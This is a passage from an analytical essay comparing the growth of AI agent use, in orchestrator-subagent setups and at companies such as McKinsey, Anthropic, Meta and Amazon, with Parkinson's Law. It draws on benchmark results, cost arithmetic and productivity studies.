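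The same team followed detailed instructions much better than the single agent, scoring 85.3% against 63.1%, though it again used about 14 times as many tokens. Whether a review helps depends on how often the first answer is wrong. Suppose a review corrects half of all wrong answers and spoils 6% of right ones. If the first agent is right 90% of the time, the review gains 5 percentage points and loses 5.4. If the first agent is right only 40% of the time, the review gains 30 points and loses 2.4. This could explain why teams often help least where a single agent already does well.

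*It Takes Workflows to Evolve Better Workflows* (2026) argues that tests like these cannot reliably show whether a team's structure is useful, because one agent can answer a single maths question on its own. That is a good reason not to generalise from Fu and colleagues' averages to large projects. The objection matters less for Parkinson's second factor, because unnecessary discussion is easiest to recognise on a task that one agent can do.

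Results on harder tasks were mixed. On GAIA, which requires several steps of searching and reading files, a team design called Jarvis solved 77 of 165 tasks with fewer tokens than the single agent, which solved 62. When Fu and colleagues switched to the model Qwen3-32B, the single agent beat all six teams. They ran each of these tests only once. The single agent could also use a search helper, so it was not strictly a single agent.

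Teams can also do far better than one agent on puzzles that require repeated checking. In *Mining the Design Space of Multi-Agent Workflows* (2026), teams of small models averaged 89.1% on a navigation puzzle, while GPT-5.4, a larger model, scored 10.0% working alone. But GPT-5.4 had only one attempt at each puzzle, so the teams' ability to retry may explain part of the gap.

### The cost of asking how things are going

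An orchestrator can also create work by supervising. *The Orchestrator's Tax* (Garg, 2026) describes one session in which Garg used Claude Code to reorganise part of a program. Four subagents were running. Three of them took about 12, 7 and 5.5 minutes, so running them in parallel saved roughly 12 minutes. While the subagents worked, the orchestrator suggested checking on them, and Garg agreed. The tool it used fetched a subagent's entire transcript, which was tens of thousands of tokens long, and a second check did the same.

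When Garg asked the orchestrator to criticise its own delegation, it answered that these checks had cost more than the work the four subagents had duplicated. He had no token counts for individual calls, so he treats that ranking as a hypothesis. It is plausible because a transcript that enters the orchestrator's context stays there, and the model reads it again at every later turn. A 30,000-token transcript that stays for 40 turns adds 1.2 million input tokens. These cost $12 at Claude Fable 5's list price, or less if the provider discounts repeated text. By comparison, each subagent in the semiconductor example cost 65 cents.

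Useful reports also stay in the orchestrator's context after it has used them. In *The Economics of Claude Code*, a blog post by the web agency Zivtech, a user reports that five subagents used 129,000 tokens and returned 25,000 tokens of results to the orchestrator. Those results helped with one decision, then stayed in the context for dozens of turns that didn't need them. *AGENTCOST01-BP04 Design agent hierarchies and delegation patterns that reduce coordination overhead*, part of AWS's guidance for its cloud customers, warns that a supervising agent costs more the more often it checks in. It recommends involving the supervisor only to assign tasks and validate results.

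Validating a result changes the program when the reviewer finds a fault, but asking a subagent about its progress normally doesn't change when it finishes. A status check is worthwhile only if the orchestrator might act on the answer, for example by stopping a subagent that is stuck. The orchestrator needed such a check in the Kimi Code run that waited for 18 unfinished subagents until its time ran out.

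Garg also found that two of the four subagents each had to learn the same part of the program before they could start. He now prefers two to four subagents at a time and treats overlapping files as a reason to merge tasks instead of adding agents. These rules come from a few sessions with one model, and he doesn't present them as general limits.

### The person who reads the results

Someone still has to decide whether to accept what the agents produce. *The Orchestration Tax is You*, a post on the programmer Addy Osmani's website, compares this person to a processor that can do only one thing at a time. Each time they return to an agent, they have to remember what it was doing, and with five agents they also worry about which one to check next. According to the post, a person who tries to keep going anyway will end up reviewing the code superficially or accepting whatever the agent wrote.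 The argument is based on experience, not measurements, but simple arithmetic supports it.

Suppose each agent delivers a result every 30 minutes, and the reviewer needs three minutes to recall the task and ten to check the work. Two agents take up 26 minutes of the reviewer's time every half hour. Five would need 65 minutes, so either finished work piles up or the reviewer checks less of it. A sixth agent would make the queue longer without getting more work properly checked.

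Most of those ten minutes of checking would be necessary even if one agent had done everything, because somebody has to make sure that the program works. But switching between agents, approving new ones and reconciling their changes take time only because there are several agents. Similarly, Official A would have had to get the English right in any case, but he had to settle G's leave only because he had a staff.

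Attempts to control agents can add to this burden. After a later session, Garg considered making the orchestrator list the subagents it wanted and wait for his approval. He decided against requiring this every time because he had no evidence that bad plans were getting through, and he expected he would soon be approving every list without thinking. The problem was that subagents did not receive the special instructions active in the main session, so he told the orchestrator to pass on the relevant ones. To avoid turning every interesting incident into what he called "a miniature bureaucracy," he required approval only for large batches and when it was unclear which subagent was responsible for a file.

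## Companies that count their agents: managers' reasons to multiply them

In early 2026, employees at Meta competed to use the most tokens, and some left agents running for hours just to climb the ranking. Agents don't compete for promotion, but the people running them may, and several companies gave employees reasons to use more agents than their work required. This heavy use became less popular once companies saw the bills, and by June, Meta, Uber and AT&T were capping their employees' AI use (Constantin, *Tokenminimizing*, 2026). So people who run agents can have the same motives as Parkinson's official A, but a company can cut back on agents within months.

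### McKinsey's 25,000 agents

McKinsey, a consulting firm with 40,000 employees, went from 3,000 agents to about 20,000 in 18 months, its chief executive, Bob Sternfels, said in an interview that Fortune (2026) reported in January. The number of agents therefore grew by about 250% a year, compared with the 5.75% that Parkinson claimed for officials. Sternfels counted the agents as part of a total staff of 60,000. IBTimes UK's *The 50/50 Future* reports that he put the number of agents nearer 25,000 at a trade show in January, and that a spokesperson confirmed the higher figure.

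A firm knows from its payroll how many people it employs. Agents are harder to count, because an agent may be a saved set of instructions that somebody uses every morning or one that nobody has used since its author saved it. The 25,000 could include both kinds, and the number running at any moment could be far lower.

*McKinsey's CEO breaks down how AI is reshaping its workforce* reports that Sternfels also said AI had saved 1.5 million hours of searching and summarising in a year. If the agents did all of that work, each of the 25,000 saved about 60 hours, or a little over an hour a week. The figure is rough because there were fewer agents for most of that year and they may have done other work too. But it gives no sign that the typical agent does anything like an employee's job, even though adding agents and employees together might suggest that.

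McKinsey advises other companies on adopting AI, so it has a good reason to publicise a large number of agents. Agents can make a consulting firm seem more important, just as subordinates did for Parkinson's official A.

The firm was less attached to its human headcount. SightsIn Plus' *McKinsey Workforce* (2026) describes a plan called "25-squared," under which McKinsey increased its client-facing staff by 25% and cut its other roles by about 25%. The output of those other roles still rose by 10%, which would mean that each remaining employee produced about 47% more. If these figures, which come from the firm itself, are right, McKinsey's managers did not simply want as many human subordinates as possible, though Sternfels remarked that growth used to mean growth in total headcount.

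### 30,000 agents at any one time

Anthropic published its number of agents for a different reason. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes figures that would help outsiders judge how much AI companies rely on AI and how well they supervise it. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026.

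This count is clearer than McKinsey's because it covers agents running at one moment, but it doesn't measure how many Anthropic created. If each agent ran for six minutes, the company created 7.2 million a day. If each ran all day, it created only 30,000.

Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic analysed more than a billion of the agents' decisions from August. If all of these came from the 30,000 agents, each agent made a decision about every 80 seconds on average, day and night.

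The total also doesn't show who started the agents. One researcher whose script starts 200 subagents adds as many to the total as 200 researchers with one agent each. The roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents in the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face count as multiplication only if agents, rather than the people running the evaluation, started most of them.

Some outside evidence suggests that Anthropic's agents were useful. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined the company's internal data and interviewed its staff. Globaia, summarising METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), reports that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speedup. Both estimates are uncertain. A speedup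 of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised METR, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

So the agents as a group probably contributed a lot. But finding out whether Anthropic needed 30,000 of them or could have managed with 15,000 would require a comparison with fewer agents.

OpenAI counts the time its agents spend running instead of the agents themselves. In mid-August 2026, its research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every human workday, up from less than one before June. That is about 25 hours, or roughly one agent running around the clock for each researcher at work. Leaving an agent running overnight for no reason inflates this measure, but splitting a job into smaller pieces doesn't, because 80 subagents that run for six minutes each count the same as one agent that runs for eight hours.

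At the prices OpenAI charges customers, its median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. The heavy users may have had work that divides well among agents, or they may have delegated too much, and the spending figures don't show which.

### Titles for the biggest users

An employee independently built the ranking at Meta, called "Claudeonomics," as Munis (2026) reported. It tracked the token use of more than 85,000 employees, listed the top 250, and awarded titles such as "Token Legend" and "Cache Wizard." In 30 days the company used 60 trillion tokens, or about 700 million per employee. The top user accounted for 281 billion, according to The Decoder, about 400 times the average.

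The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* calculates that these tokens would have cost $900 million at Anthropic's list prices, and perhaps over $100 million with the discount Meta probably gets. It also reports that people at the top of the ranking were producing throwaway work, as colleagues could see from their prompts. According to SemiAnalysis, some employees had agents do research for hours just to burn tokens. Shopifreaks' *Meta's Claudeonomics AI token leaderboard was taken down* (2026) reports that others told agents to make meaningless changes to code.

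This is over-delegation, and its cause is obvious. Like Moonshot's bonus for starting subagents, the ranking rewarded employees for using agents whether or not the agents achieved anything. Moonshot planned from the start to withdraw its bonus, whereas Meta's ranking ended because of publicity, two days after the technology news site The Information wrote about it. The closing notice, which Fortune quotes, gave the reason as "data from this dashboard being shared externally," and a Meta spokesperson said the employee who built the ranking had decided to remove it. Neither mentioned waste, although one employee had already complained internally about the energy used by tokenmaxxing, as people called the practice.

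Amazon ranked employees by how much they used AI tools, and several admitted to 404 Media that they had cheated to move up. One did so after managers said that employee wasn't using AI enough. Amazon had told employees that their token use would not count in performance reviews, but some still worried that managers were watching it, according to Fortune (May 2026). When Amazon ended the ranking, it said the ranking had met its goal of encouraging AI use, but employees suspected that the real reasons were cheating and cost.

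The Amazon employees who cheated by starting useless agents were protecting their careers, as official A does in Parkinson's story. But A asks for more staff himself, and his superiors merely approve the request. The Amazon employees were under pressure from managers and started the agents to produce the number those managers seemed to want.

People who sell AI encouraged the practice. Jensen Huang heads Nvidia, which makes chips that process tokens. He said something was wrong if an engineer paid $500,000 a year wasn't using $250,000 of tokens, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Workplaces look for cheaper AI as 'tokenmaxxing' fades as a corporate fad* (2026). At 65 cents for each subagent in the semiconductor example, that sum pays for about 385,000 subagents a year, or more than 1,500 every working day. Sam Altman of OpenAI, which sells tokens, said he was excited to see what tokenmaxxing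 start-ups would do. Parkinson's account has no equivalent of this profit motive, because no one made money by supplying the Admiralty with clerks.

The Week's *Tokenmaxxing* reports that token budgets are also becoming a form of pay, alongside stock options and bonuses. An engineer who regards a large allowance as part of the job has a personal reason to defend it and use it up. Supporters of high token use argue that people learn what a new technology can do only by using it heavily. That is a reasonable case for a period of experiment, but ranking employees by token use doesn't distinguish those who learned something from those who just left an agent running.

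### A target of twice as many changes

Some companies go further and require employees to use AI. Shopify made effective use of AI "a fundamental expectation" of all its staff, and Coinbase dismissed engineers who did not adopt the tools. Both examples come from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which studies what happened after another software company set its engineers a target.

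In June 2025, that company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by the number of merged pull requests (proposed changes accepted into a program) per engineer per month. He and colleagues had data on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average number merged per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

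The number of pull requests rose by only about 10% soon after the target was announced. A larger jump would be expected if developers were simply gaming the target. Most of the increase came after each developer began using AI, and it grew with use. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers were not just cutting their work into smaller pieces. Length is weaker evidence of this than it would have been a few years ago, because an agent can write 61 lines as easily as 35. The researchers' main estimate, which allows for changes that affected everyone in the same month, is that AI multiplied a developer's pull requests by 1.46.

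Meta's ranking and this company's target had very different effects, probably because Meta counted tokens, which anyone can use up, while this company counted merged pull requests, which have to pass at least some kind of check. The researchers still stress that they did not measure how much the additional code accomplished.

The company set no limit on tokens, and monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. Pull requests per developer rose only 1.7-fold over the same period, so spending per pull request increased more than tenfold. A rough calculation still suggests the extra money wasn't wasted. The extra $814 a month per developer came with about 18 more pull requests, or $45 for each. If most of them were useful, that is much cheaper than paying engineers to write them. The $45 excludes other AI tools and the time of human reviewers,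 whose load doubled. It includes automated reviews if they ran on Claude Code. The share of pull requests reviewed automatically rose from about 19% to 84%, so software that wrote code was creating work for software that checked it, much as Parkinson's officials did for each other.

### 180% more commits and 30% more releases

A larger study followed the work further, from writing code to releasing it. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. These are the combined effects of automatic code completion, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone:

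| What the developer produced | Compared with no AI tools |
| --- | --- |
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

These developers seemed to be doing the work of 17 people when measured by lines of code, but the work of 1.3 when measured by releases.

Demirer and colleagues explain the difference by the human work that remains at each stage, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and this human effort is 0.25, which means that more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. A simplified version of a single stage, with equal weight on code and human effort, is

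output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

where all three quantities start at 1. If human effort stays at 1, doubling the code raises output by about 21%. An unlimited amount of code raises it by only 26%.

If this explanation is right, agents can do their own task well and still add little to the final product. A 30% increase in releases is a real gain, and it may understate the benefit, since a team that publishes monthly could be putting more into each version.

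The figures for finished apps are less encouraging. In the four marketplaces the researchers studied, including Apple's App Store and Google Play, the number of new apps grew moderately overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. A growing share of new apps failed to find even a modest audience. The data can't show whether many of the additional apps were poor or people had not yet discovered them. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use, which many of their agents work on.

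### Cutting agents when the bills arrive

Agents have no tenure and cost nothing more once somebody stops them. Companies often pay for them by the token, so the finance department regularly sees how much they cost and can use that information even if nobody knows which agents are useful.

The cost can grow fast enough to attract attention. Jue Wang, a consultant at Bain, told the Los Angeles Times that her clients' token costs had been doubling almost every other month. In her example, a company with 20,000 developers spends $200 a month on each, or $4 million in total. If that doubled every two months, it would reach $32 million a month after six months.

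Companies responded quickly. Meta had a ranking for heavy AI users in April but had capped AI use by June, and Constantin lists Amazon's decision to scrap its ranking as part of the same shift. By July, many companies were looking for "model routing," which sends easy requests to cheaper models. This is good evidence that the people who pay for agents can overrule the people who enjoy having them, a power Parkinson's taxpayers did not have over the Admiralty.

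However, a company could spend less and still run more agents. A subagent that costs 65 cents on an expensive model would cost about three cents on a model with a twentieth of the price. A company that switched could run ten times as many subagents and still cut its bill in half.

Some agents may be harder to give up than their price suggests. If the company that He and colleagues studied switched off its automated reviewers, its human reviewers, whose load has already doubled, would have to take back that work. Engineers who count tokens as part of their pay may see a smaller token allowance as a pay cut.

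Small standing agents could also keep running because nobody notices them. Suppose an employee sets up an agent that checks a database every night for 65 cents, then moves to another job. The agent costs $237 a year, too little for anyone in finance to investigate. A company with 25,000 such agents would spend nearly $6 million a year on them.
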